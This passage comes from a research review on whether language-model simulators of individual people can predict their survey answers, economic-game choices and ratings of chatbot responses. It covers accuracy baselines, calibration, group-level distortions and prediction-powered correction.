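| Sample average, for everyone | 0.65 | – |
| Demographics | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Interview | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Survey answers | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Interview and survey | 0.47 | 0.86 |
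| The person, two weeks later | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The combined simulator closed about half of the gap between demographic simulation and the retest on each measure. But the correlations make all the simulators look more accurate than they are. They compare traits within one person, so a simulator can raise its correlation by rating agreeableness above neuroticism, which is the order for most people. Demographic simulation reached 0.73 this way, with the same average error as a method that gives everybody identical scores. Telling which of two people is more agreeable is harder. Across people, the interview-based simulator's trait scores correlated with the real ones at only 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the retest.

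In the economic games, giving the simulator people's self-reports did not clearly improve its predictions. Participants made choices such as how much of a sum to give to a stranger, how much to entrust to someone who might return a share of it, and whether to pay into a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulator's average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the interview and survey combined, a difference that could be chance. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and using participants' own retest choices gave 0.21. Within each game, the choices of the simulator given both interview and survey correlated with participants' choices at 0.11, compared with 0.44 for the retest choices.

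None of the transcripts stated how the person would play, and a language model that searched them found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases, so the simulators stayed close to the model's defaults. With no personal information, the model entrusted 50% of its money and paid 50% into the common fund. The combined simulators averaged 52% and 56%, whereas real participants averaged 68% and 74%. Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.24, but mainly by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

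This failure matters for oversight because the games were the only part of the main tests in which participants' choices had consequences for them. A two-hour conversation about someone's life seems to reveal a fair amount about how they will answer a survey but very little about what they will do with money. The games are also hard for anyone to predict, since participants made the same choice only 53% of the time when they played twice.

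### Errors that appear only in the group

A set of simulators can predict each person well and still misdescribe the people as a group. If every member of a group is somewhat more likely to answer yes than no, the best guess for each of them is yes. Simulators that give these best guesses will all answer yes, even though the real group is divided.

Park and colleagues measured eight distortions of this general kind. The last column of the table gives the share of each distortion that disappeared when simulators were given people's interviews and surveys instead of only their demographics.

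| Distortion | Demographics | Interview and survey | People | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages (error in standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Too little variety (spread relative to people's) | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Wrong mix of answers (distance in answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Answers too closely linked (average correlation between questions) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
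| Opinions reduced to one dimension (share of variation it explains) | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Opinions too aligned with ideology (average correlation) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Exaggerated experimental effects (multiple of the real effect) | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Choices too self-interested (excess toward the most profitable choice) | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median share removed was 53.5%. The fine-tuned model removed a median of 69%, but it did not reduce the last distortion either. Most of the combined simulators' excess self-interest came from the common fund, where keeping the money pays best and they kept more than people did.

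Not all of this is due to language models. The decision trees, which also made a single best guess for each person, produced about as little variety as the combined simulators. They also linked answers too closely, though less than the simulators did. Better interviews might not fix a problem that comes from always guessing the most likely answer. Drawing answers at random according to their probabilities would restore the variety but make the simulator less accurate about each person. If a person has a 70% chance of answering yes, always guessing yes is right 70% of the time, while a random draw is right 58% of the time. A developer has to choose between being as accurate as possible about each person and giving a realistic picture of the whole group.

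When a large survey already includes a question, its results are a better source on the group's answers than either kind of simulator. The answer frequencies in the public 2022 General Social Survey were closer to the participants' own frequencies than those of any prompted simulator. However, these survey frequencies don't show how one participant's answers differ from another's.

The exaggerated effects would do the most damage in testing AI systems. In the five psychology experiments, participants saw one of two versions of a situation or compared two versions, and the researchers measured how much the difference mattered. The simulators usually got the direction right but overstated the size about fivefold. A researcher who planned new studies from the interview-based simulators' results would recruit between 3 and 20 people per group for four of the experiments, when the real effects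 called for 21 to 145. If the same exaggeration carried over to comparisons of two chatbots, a slight preference among users would look like a decisive one. (The 2024 version had reported a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real effect sizes. Correcting a statistical error lowered it to 0.68 for those simulators. The newer combined ones reach 0.92, but five experiments are too few for either figure to be reliable.)

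### Calibration and the Brier score

A simulator's single best guess does not show how likely it is to be right. Running the simulator again does not help much, because simulators repeat their answers more often than people do. In a second run on 200 participants, the combined simulator repeated 95% of its survey answers, while the participants repeated 80% of theirs. The simulator's consistency therefore does not indicate how settled the person's opinion is.

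A simulator can instead give a probability for each possible answer. It is well calibrated if those probabilities match what happens, so that answers it rates at 70% turn out to be the person's answer 70% of the time. The usual overall measure of such forecasts is the Brier score. If p is the probability given to an answer, and o is 1 when the person gives that answer and 0 when they don't,

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

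Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

Uncertainty depends on how varied the outcomes are, and no forecaster can change it. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases in which an answer is likely from cases in which it is unlikely. A skill score then compares the forecaster with a simple reference:

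skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference Brier score)

Suppose that 70% of a hospital's patients would let an AI system read their medical records. One model gives every patient a 70% chance of agreeing. It is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of them do agree, but it does not distinguish between patients. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. A second model gives half of the patients a 90% chance and the other half 50%, and the patients in each half agree at the predicted rate. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.17. Its skill relative to the first model is 1 − 0.17/0.21, or 0.19. Calibration cannot distinguish the two models, but only the second would help decide which patients to ask.

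Park and colleagues tested the probabilities that three kinds of simulator assigned to 200 participants' survey answers. They compared these with a baseline that always uses each answer's frequency in the whole sample as its probability.

| Forecast based on | Miscalibration | Resolution | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies in the sample | near 0 | about 0.057 | 0 |
| Demographics | 0.0001 | 0.062 | 0.03 |
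| Interview | 0.0004 | 0.089 | 0.21 |
| Interview and survey | 0.0014 | 0.102 | 0.28 |

All three kinds were very well calibrated, but the best calibrated was the least informative. Demographic simulation did almost nothing that a table of survey results could not do. Even the table has some resolution, because a forecaster who knows which questions get lopsided answers can be confident about those without knowing anything about the respondent. The self-reports account for the resolution above 0.057.

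A skill of 0.28 is useful but modest. In the hospital example, a model with this skill might sort the patients into two equal halves, one with a 94% chance of agreeing and the other with 46%. The hospital could then be fairly sure about patients in the first half, but its guesses about those in the second would be little better than a coin toss.

Good calibration would still be useful. A developer could accept a simulator's prediction when the simulator gives one answer a probability of at least 95% and ask the real person otherwise, with a known error rate among the accepted predictions. But the test covered familiar survey questions whose results have been public for decades, and it averaged over people and topics, so a simulator that is calibrated on average could still be overconfident about one group of people and underconfident about another. The test also didn't cover the economic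 games, where the simulators' guesses were no better than the average choice. Before relying on such a threshold for judgments of AI behavior, a developer would have to collect real people's judgments of that behavior and check the simulator's probabilities against them.

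## Whether simulators know the person or only the average answer

The average answer to a question, its item mean, is often close to what any particular person would say. A model can therefore score well at predicting individuals while having information only about people in general. Park and colleagues' simulators did clearly better than a prediction that is the same for everyone. In similar comparisons by other researchers, with different people and questions, most simulators did hardly better than such a prediction, and some did worse.

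### Taking the average out of an answer

Any answer is the sum of two parts:

answer = item mean + deviation

Suppose patients rate their trust in AI diagnosis from 0 to 100, the average is 40, and one patient answers 65, a deviation of +25. The average is the same for every patient, so a simulator of this patient has to predict the +25 correctly.

A prediction that leaves out the deviation can still look impressive. Here are two people's answers to two questions:

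| Question | Item mean | Ana | Ben | Prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you trust AI to read X-rays? | 40 | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| Should a doctor check its work? | 80 | 90 | 70 | 80 |

The predictions are never off by more than 10 points, and their correlation with the four answers is 0.89. The correlation is high only because one question gets higher answers than the other. Subtracting the item means turns Ana's answers into −10 and +10, Ben's into +10 and −10, and all the predictions into zero, so the predictions don't distinguish Ana from Ben.

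*Item-Mean Surrogates* turns this subtraction into a test. It takes the item mean away from both the human answers and the predictions, and correlates what is left over all pairs of person and question:

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (answer − item mean) with (prediction − item mean)]²

The score runs from 0 to 100%. It is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.2 gives only 4%. Shrinking every deviation by the same proportion does not lower the score. A simulator that put Ana at −5 and +5 and Ben at +5 and −5 would score 100%, even though it halves every deviation.

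Few researchers have checked their simulators this way. *Item-Mean Surrogates* reviewed 52 papers that applied simulated answers to some empirical question. Of these, 35 checked only the averages and 11 also looked at how widely the answers spread. Only six compared predictions with the same person's answers to several questions, and none of the six reported how well the item mean would have done. (Park and colleagues' 2026 revision does report a baseline of this kind.)

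### Nineteen new studies with the same people

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science Advances*) reports an unusually broad test. It uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions over almost two and a half hours. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. The others covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biases in judgment, and prices.

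In spring 2025 the researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as each participant, with that person's whole record in the prompt.

The accuracy measure gives partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation between simulated and real answers across people, which shows whether the simulators correctly predicted who would give higher answers than others.

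| What the prompt contained | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers improved accuracy over 14 demographic facts by 0.002, a difference that could be chance. They did raise the correlation, though only to a level that Peng and colleagues compare to the one between height and intelligence. (The model with no personal information scores above zero because participants in the same study sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

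The correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people of the same age, sex and income answer 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A demographic simulator predicts 3 for both and is off by one each time. A simulator with their full records predicts 3 and 5, which is still off by one each time but puts the two people in the right order. Such a simulator could help a researcher choose whom to interview, but it would be a poor guide to what either person would say.

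Other setups did not help much. The researchers tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers. The best correlation, 0.232, came from the original GPT-4.1 with the randomness in its output turned off.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then found five patterns in the errors. The most basic is that the simulators differed too little from one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulators' answers were on average 0.252 away from the real answers, but only 0.175 away from the answers the same model gave with no information about anyone.

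They were closer still, at 0.132, to the answers of the demographic simulators. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign of stereotyping, but the distances probably exaggerate the problem. Two runs of one model share its tendencies, and neither contains the random variation in human answers, so even a simulator that used a person's record well might be closer to another run than to the person. The tiny gain in accuracy over demographics is better evidence of stereotyping. In their own study, Park and colleagues tested directly whether simulators agreed more with the person or with the demographic prediction. Those built from a short self-description agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points, while those built from interviews and surveys agreed more with the person, by 3.6.

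The simulators were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Some of this difference may arise because groups that answer less consistently are harder to predict. Park and colleagues found a gap of 2.7 points between the education groups that their combined simulators predicted best and worst, and a gap of 3.5 points in how consistently such groups repeated their own answers. The figures for income were similar. Religious attendance was the exception, because adding interviews and surveys made the gap larger than it was with demographics alone.

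A fourth distortion concerns opinions. Compared with the people they represented, the simulators trusted others more and were more willing to pay taxes for health care. They were also fonder of technology, accepting hiring algorithms more readily, finding targeted advertising less intrusive, and rating creative ideas lower when they came from humans. This distortion is especially worrying for anyone who wants simulated people to judge AI systems, because a simulated panel could approve of conduct that the real panel would reject.

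Finally, the simulators were too knowledgeable and too rational. They tended to show perfect knowledge on factual questions, which the participants did not have. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, saw the same tendency when they ran other models on the Twin-2K-500 records. In one classic scenario, around 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine, but five of the models refused it for between 0.2% and 9.4% of participants.

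Simulators may reproduce some human mistakes by repeating published findings. People tend to stay with whichever option someone has preselected for them. Peng and colleagues' simulators showed this effect strongly in a famous published experiment but not in a newly designed one, most likely because the model's training data described the famous experiment. A simulator's ability to reproduce a well-known finding therefore tells us little about how it will behave in a new situation.

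Experts can't easily guess where simulators will go wrong, either. In one test, 68 scholars and managers predicted the results of five of the experiments, both for people and for simulators. Their ranges included the true effect among people in all five experiments, but the simulators' effect in only two.

### A baseline that ignores the person

*Item-Mean Surrogates* reanalyzed these predictions together with simulators from three other datasets. Across 133 questions from the new studies, the average simulated answer correlated with the average human answer at 0.774. The model was thus fairly good at telling which questions would get high answers and which would get low ones. (It was much less good at the exact averages. Peng and colleagues put its typical error at about what a researcher would get by asking only ten people.)

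The comparison that matters is with a baseline that gives everyone the same prediction, namely the average of other participants' answers to that question.

| Dataset | Language model | Simulator's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, repeated questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
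| 40 social science experiments | Qwen, fine-tuned on 170 others | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The baseline beat the language models in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. It had the advantage of using real people's answers to the same question, which the language models did not have. A developer with a new question would not have those answers either, so the baseline is not a practical substitute for a simulator. But the comparison shows that 75% accuracy is no evidence that a simulator has used any information about the person.

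The simulators' predictions contained a small but real signal about each individual. When the researchers randomly reassigned the predictions to other participants in the same study 10,000 times, de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.04%, compared with 4.4% when each prediction was matched to the right person.

Noise, which no simulator could predict, explains only part of the simulators' shortfall. Twin-2K-500 participants answered some of the questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation in their deviations from the item mean persisted between the two occasions. That is the highest de-meaned R² any predictor could reach on these questions. The simulators reached 5.3%, only about 9% of that maximum.

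A general tendency to answer high or low accounts for only 6.4 of the 61.2 points of this stable variation. The other 54.8 are specific to the question, as when someone who is relaxed about most new technology strongly objects to AI in schools. The language model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of that part.

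The records contain more information than the language model extracted. A simple regression trained on other participants' answers to each question reached a de-meaned R² of 15.4% on the repeated questions and 9.0% on the new studies, which still leaves most of the stable variation unexplained. Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with decision trees, which predicted people's answers with a correlation below 0.29 even after training on 650 other participants' answers to the same question. The simulators did respectably by comparison, since the trees needed answers from about 180 people to match the simulators' correlation, though only about 75 to match their accuracy.

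Fine-tuning can hide a simulator's failure to predict individuals. After GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers, the spread of its predictions on the new studies rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, which would look like a success at the group level. But the predictions contained less than half as much of the question-specific signal as before, so they matched individual participants less well.

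The gains from fine-tuning may also not carry over to new questions. One version of the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 7.6% on the 170 experiments it was trained on and 0.7% on 40 others. An ordinary GPT-4o-mini scored 1.8% on those 40. Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model may have the same weakness.

Correcting the averages does not recover the differences between individuals either. Zhang and Ma used real answers from part of the sample to adjust the simulated personality scores for everyone else. Shifting each question's predictions to the right level almost eliminated errors in the average scores but had little effect on the correlations across people.

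### Better results from a German panel

*Synthetic Personalities* found a much stronger individual signal, using data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey. The researchers took 911 of the survey's questions, set aside 183 at random as a test, and put each person's answers to the other 728 in the prompt along with basic demographics. They did this for 500 people, with three open models small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

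The best average correlation across people was 0.590, three times what Peng and colleagues found. The same model reached 0.299 with demographics alone. Without its step-by-step reasoning mode, its accuracy was 76.2% with the full record and about 65% with no personal information. Going from demographics to the full record added 8.6 points on the questions the model got wrong most often without a record, compared with 2.2 points on the easiest ones.

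*Synthetic Personalities* suggests that the panel's questions reveal more about individuals than the personality and cognitive tests in Twin-2K-500 do. That may be right, but the choice of test questions could also explain the result. Because the researchers drew them at random from the same survey, many were probably closely related to questions in the prompt, even though near-duplicates had been removed. Most also concerned people's circumstances. Migration and integration made up 22% of the test, housing and household matters 16%, and work 15%. Attitudes, values and personality together made up less than 4%. A model can infer a good deal about someone's income from their job, rent and family, but this does not show that it could infer their opinion of a chatbot.

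### Why the findings disagree

The choice of score accounts for some of the disagreement. *Twin-2K-500* reported that its simulators reached 88% of people's own consistency. When *Item-Mean Surrogates* reconstructed that calculation, the simulators reached 89%, while the average answer to each question reached 93%. Zhang and Ma obtained both favorable and unfavorable results from the same predictions. Correlations across several questions within one person were medium to large, but most correlations across people on one question were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. The high personality correlations that Park and colleagues report are within-person correlations.

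Park and colleagues' results do not disappear under a stricter score, however. On attitude and background questions, their combined simulators beat the most common answer by 13.5 points, whereas the simulators in the four datasets above did worse than the item mean. On survey questions with ordered answers, the researchers estimate a correlation of 0.64 between simulators and people, compared with 0.76 between people's own two sets of answers. Their method estimates the correlation between underlying attitudes, which is usually higher than the correlation between recorded answers, but 0.64 is still far above 0.20.

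The evidence suggests that newer language models don't explain the revised study's more favorable results, even though it used Claude Opus 5.5 and the less favorable studies mostly used older models. Park and colleagues ran the same simulations on GPT-4o, which is older than the GPT-4.1 used in the 19 studies. Moving to Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about four points, from 56.2% to 60.4% with demographics and from 68.3% to 72.8% with interviews and surveys. But interviews and surveys added about 12 points over demographics with either model. The good results of small open models on the German panel also suggest that newer models aren't the reason. None of these studies ran a model as recent as Opus 5.5 on the 19 new studies, so some improvement there remains possible.

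Park and colleagues' simulators were equally accurate with survey answers alone, so the interview does not explain their accuracy either. Literal overlap between the interview and the test can explain only a little of it, because the revised study removed the matching questions.

The best-supported explanation is how closely a person's record bears on the question. On the ten Twin-2K-500 questions that asked whether people supported particular policies, the language model recovered 13.4 points of question-specific signal. On 29 questions from other tasks, it recovered only 0.4, though those questions had nearly as much stable signal to recover. In Zhang and Ma's tests of personality prediction, the parts of the record most related to personality did almost as well as the whole record. In Park and colleagues' study, the same model, using the same records of the same people, predicted attitudes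 well but predicted choices about money in economic games no better than demographics did.

These comparisons cannot show whether the missing information was absent from the records or present but unused. They are also hard to reconcile with one result from *Synthetic Personalities*, in which the number of questions mattered but picking the most informative ones worked no better than picking at random. Perhaps each extra question from a broad survey raises the chance that one of them is relevant, but nobody tested that.

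The effect of question type itself is harder to determine. The General Social Survey asks about settled facts and opinions, and language models were trained on decades of writing about its results. Many of the 19 studies asked for a reaction to something participants had just seen. But a question being well known is clearly not enough, because the simulators also did badly on economic games and well-known psychology experiments. Settled attitudes may be easier to infer than fresh reactions even when the record is equally relevant to both, but this is still conjecture. An experiment could test it by asking the same people both kinds of question and varying whether their records contain related answers.

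Judging what an unfamiliar AI system has done is more like the tasks in the 19 new studies than the questions in the General Social Survey. The simulators did somewhat better than usual on questions about how people deal with technology, and worse than usual on politics and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. For a developer whose records contain no judgments of similar AI behavior, a correlation of around 0.2 is a more realistic starting assumption than 0.6.

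## Simulated ratings of AI outputs and how real answers correct them

For AI training, the most relevant test of a simulator is whether it can predict which of two responses a given rater would prefer. Several teams tried this in 2026, and their simulators captured only a little about each rater. Even a weak simulator can help produce a sound estimate of a whole group's views if some members of the group answer the questions themselves.

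### Predicting one rater's comparisons

For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), He, Qi and colleagues recruited 32 professional annotators to judge pairs of chatbot responses from Anthropic's public dataset for training assistants. In one task the annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other the more harmless one. They could also answer that the two were equal. Each task had 700 conversations and 21 annotators, who each judged 100 pairs. Ten annotators did both tasks. Afterwards the annotators watched a replay of their session and explained their decisions aloud. The software also logged their mouse movements, clicks and pauses.

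The researchers kept 60 of each annotator's judgments for testing. They drew one, two, four or eight examples from the other 40 to put in the prompt, with or without the spoken explanations and the mouse data. The model first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference and then, if so, which response they would prefer. The researchers tested four models, the newest from early 2025, for a total of 64 setups.

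| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the three labels | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Language model without examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Simulators, average of 64 setups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Always the annotator's most frequent label | 49.9% | 46.8% |
| Recommended setup | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The simulators clearly beat random guessing, but they did not clearly beat a rule that always predicts whichever of the three labels the annotator uses most. On average, they were two points worse than this rule on harmlessness and four points better on helpfulness, and with only 21 annotators per task, either difference could be due to chance.

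The prompts put the simulators at a disadvantage here. The researchers balanced the examples between pairs on which the annotator had a preference and pairs on which they had none, so the model could not tell from them how often the annotator chose "equal", and the rule depends on that frequency. People called the two responses equally harmless in 44% of cases, while the simulators predicted this in 10% to 20%.

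The recommended setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and spoken explanations, scored eight or nine points above the rule. But He and colleagues chose it after seeing the results of all 64 setups, so some of its lead is probably luck. However accurate the rule was, it would be useless for training an AI system, because it gives every pair the annotator's most frequent label. If that label is "equal", the rule never shows which response is better.

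The best evidence that the simulators learned something about individuals is that their accuracy fell when the prompt contained another annotator's judgments, from 47.7% to 45.0% on harmlessness and from 51.5% to 47.1% on helpfulness. In 20% to 23% of judgments, an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged the same pair. The simulators gave the annotator's label in 36% to 37% of these cases. Predicting the majority label would always be wrong here, so He and colleagues take the result as evidence that the simulators picked up individual differences, but random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

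Spoken explanations helped more than anything else, raising average accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness compared with judgments alone. However, an annotator needed just under a minute to judge a pair and about five more to explain the decision. The mouse data took no extra time to collect but made the predictions worse.

Annotators were harder to simulate if they often disagreed with their colleagues or often called two helpful responses equal. This is a problem for anyone who wants simulators to preserve minority views, because a developer can already guess the judgments of people who agree with the majority.

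He and colleagues did not ask the annotators to repeat their judgments, so nobody knows how close 58% is to the best possible score. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI responses after three days and favored the same response 68.0% of the time. That study was small and used a different task, but it suggests that even a very good simulator of a rater would often predict the rater's choice incorrectly.

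### Larger studies of individual raters

Two studies used PRISM, a public dataset for which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots in late 2023 and rated their responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used ordinary statistical models, rather than simulators, to test how much knowing about a rater improves predictions of their preferences. A model trained on everybody's ratings put 65.8% of new pairs of responses in the right order. Adding information about the rater, including stated priorities, demographics, written feedback and ratings from other conversations, improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better model of the pooled ratings, with no personal information, improved it by 1.11 points.

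Raters still wanted different things. For example, some consistently rewarded long responses more than others did. But half of the raters had held six conversations or fewer, too few to measure one person's taste. When Chen and colleagues estimated each rater's tastes separately from each half of that rater's conversations, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02. Specific remarks, such as a request for shorter answers, revealed more about a rater's taste for length than general priorities did.

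*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated rankings of chatbots with real ones. Two years after the original study, 530 of its participants returned to talk to four chatbots, without knowing which was which, and rank them. GPT-4o then simulated each person from their demographics, their description of their values and their account of how an AI should behave. It read that person's conversations and ranked the same four chatbots.

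In 1,855 comparisons covering 497 people, the simulators picked the person's favorite chatbot 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People had also scored each chatbot from 0 to 100, and their scores and rankings agreed on the favorite in 68.8% of cases. The simulators therefore closed about a third of the gap between chance and human consistency. Their accuracy fell to 32.3% when they held their own conversations with the chatbots instead of reading the person's.

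The same simulators appeared very accurate for the group as a whole. The four chatbots' overall strengths, estimated from simulated rankings, correlated at 0.99 with those estimated from human rankings, although the simulators that read people's conversations reversed the top two. Errors about individuals can cancel out when their rankings are combined. For instance, these simulators ranked the first chatbot in the prompt as the best 34% of the time and the last one only 15% of the time, while people showed much less of this bias. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, so the bias favored no chatbot overall, but it still made many individual predictions wrong.

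GPT-4o is old, and a prompt of this kind is a basic way to build a simulator, but newer models have not solved the related problem of predicting how people in general rate personalized responses. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that reward models trained for this purpose reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, roughly the same as strong language models such as GPT-5.4.

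### Correcting a simulated average

A developer with few real ratings might simply add simulated ones to the training data. *PerSPL* (2026) does something similar for personal reward models, supplementing a user's few comparisons with labels that the system predicts for that user on many other responses. Predicted labels can carry the predictor's errors into whatever a developer trains on them. Statisticians have a safer method for cases in which the goal is an average over a group, called prediction-powered inference. It uses real answers to measure the simulators' average error and then removes it:

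estimate = average simulated answer for everyone + average of (real − simulated) among the people asked

Suppose a hospital has simulators of 10,000 patients and wants to know what share of the patients would prefer response A to response B. The simulators predict 70%. The hospital then asks 100 patients chosen at random. Their simulators had predicted that 68% would prefer A, but only 60% do. The simulators overestimated by 8 points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 patients is 70 − 8, or 62%.

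This removes the bias however bad the simulators are. If they exaggerate support for A by 20 points, the exaggeration raises the first term by 20 and lowers the second by 20. Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see:

estimate = average real answer + (average simulated answer for everyone − average simulated answer for the people asked)

Here, the estimate is 60 + (70 − 68) = 62. With random sampling, the part in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is right on average. In any one sample, it corrects for chance differences between the sampled patients and patients in general. Judging by the simulated answers, the 100 patients were slightly less favorable to A, so the estimate moves up by two points.

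That adjustment helps only if patients with higher simulated support also tend to support A more in their real answers. If the predictions are unrelated to the real answers, it adds noise. The improved version of the method therefore multiplies the part in brackets by a weight between 0 and 1, where 0 removes the simulators' predictions from the estimate and 1 gives the formula above.

The guarantee holds only if the patients who answer are a random sample of the population that the simulators represent, or if the hospital knows each patient's chance of selection and adjusts for it. If patients who dislike AI ignore the request, the correction will miss their simulators' errors. Fine-tuning the simulators on the same 100 answers would also break the guarantee, because the simulators would then make smaller errors for the patients who gave them than for everyone else.

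Asking real people only where the simulator is unsure would also break the guarantee, unless the hospital checked a random selection of the confident predictions too. A related problem arises when people's earlier votes determine which AI systems they compare next. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume this doesn't happen. The paper extends the method to language model rankings where it does.

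### What a real answer is worth

Removing bias does not make an estimate precise. How much precision the simulators add depends on r, the correlation between simulated and real answers across people. With the best weight and a practically unlimited number of simulated people, n real answers are worth

effective number of answers = n / (1 − r²)

This is because r² is the share of the variation in people's answers that the simulators can account for, and the method removes sampling error only from that share. If the simulators cover only N other people, r² / (1 + n/N) replaces r². The table shows what 100 real answers are worth.

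| Correlation r | Unlimited simulated people | 1,000 simulated people | 100 simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 104 | 102 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 109 | 105 |
| 0.6 | 156 | 149 | 122 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 239 | 147 |

At a correlation of 0.2, which is typical for new kinds of questions, a million simulated patients would help the hospital about as much as asking four more real ones. That gain wouldn't justify thousands of long interviews to build the simulators, although a hospital that already had simulators could reuse them for other questions. At 0.6, which is typical for questions closely related to people's records, the hospital would need more than a third fewer real answers.

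The weight given to the predictions also matters. In the 19 new studies with Twin-2K-500 participants, GPT-4.1's predictions correlated with people's answers at about 0.2 and varied about 63% as much. Adding predictions like these at full weight would make an estimate from 100 real answers only as precise as one from 87 real answers alone. At a weight of about 0.3, it would be as precise as one from 104. Full weight helps only when the correlation is more than half the ratio of the predictions' spread to the answers' spread, or above roughly 0.32 here. Researchers usually have to estimate the best weight from the same few real answers, and a bad estimate can cancel out a small gain.

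### Whether simulators can replace part of a sample

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into a test. Suppose a study planned for 1,000 participants but got only 900. Simulators are "statistically substitutable" for the missing 100 if combining their answers with the 900 real ones gives an estimate that is still valid and at least as precise as 1,000 real answers would have given. Substitutability depends on the question and the study, so the same simulators can pass for one question and fail for another.

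Simulated people can replace a given share of a sample only if the squared correlation (r²) is larger than that share. Replacing 10% requires a correlation above 0.32, replacing a quarter requires one above 0.50, and replacing half requires one above 0.71. The number of simulated people needed rises steeply as the correlation falls toward the threshold. If a sample of 1,000 is cut to 900, making up for the missing 100 participants takes 1,500 simulated people at a correlation of 0.40 and about 10,000 at 0.33.

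The researchers applied the test to 12 classic experiments on judgment and choice in Twin-2K-500, using the GPT-4.1-mini predictions published with the dataset. Each experiment compares answers to two versions of a question, so they calculated the correlation within each version. A simulator can reproduce the average difference between versions without predicting who gives unusually high or low answers to either. Four of the 12 experiments show that these two abilities have little to do with each other. Effects are in standard deviations.

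| What differed between versions | Real effect | Simulated effect | Correlation | 100 real answers worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome described as a loss or a gain | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 100 |
| High or low number mentioned before a guess | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 100 |
| Policy scenario with the political sides reversed | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 103 |
| Benefit described as 98% or as 500 lives | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.26 | 107 |

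In the first experiment, the simulators came close to the real effect but would not have reduced the number of participants needed. In the last, they got the direction of the effect wrong, but their answers provided the most useful information about individuals. This is possible because real answers can correct an average error in the simulated ones, but can't make up for a lack of correlation between the two. The median correlation over all 12 was 0.03.

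Wang and colleagues then hid some of the real answers and tested whether the simulators could make up for them. In the full-size studies, the simulators never made up for a missing 10% of answers in 500 attempts per experiment. When the planned sample was only 128 people, chance played a larger part, and the simulators succeeded in 18% of attempts for the best experiment, 3% for the next best and at most 1% for the others.

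These experiments may be an unfair test, since a participant's record has little bearing on most of them. The researchers therefore added a study of 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans in which party membership obviously matters. Participants had rated how warmly they felt toward each party and how "evolved and civilized" its members were, and had guessed how the other side would answer. Each side overestimated the other's hostility by 24 to 38 points. Of six models that simulated these people, GPT-5.4 had the highest average correlation, 0.22. At that correlation, adding simulated answers would make 100 real answers worth about 105.

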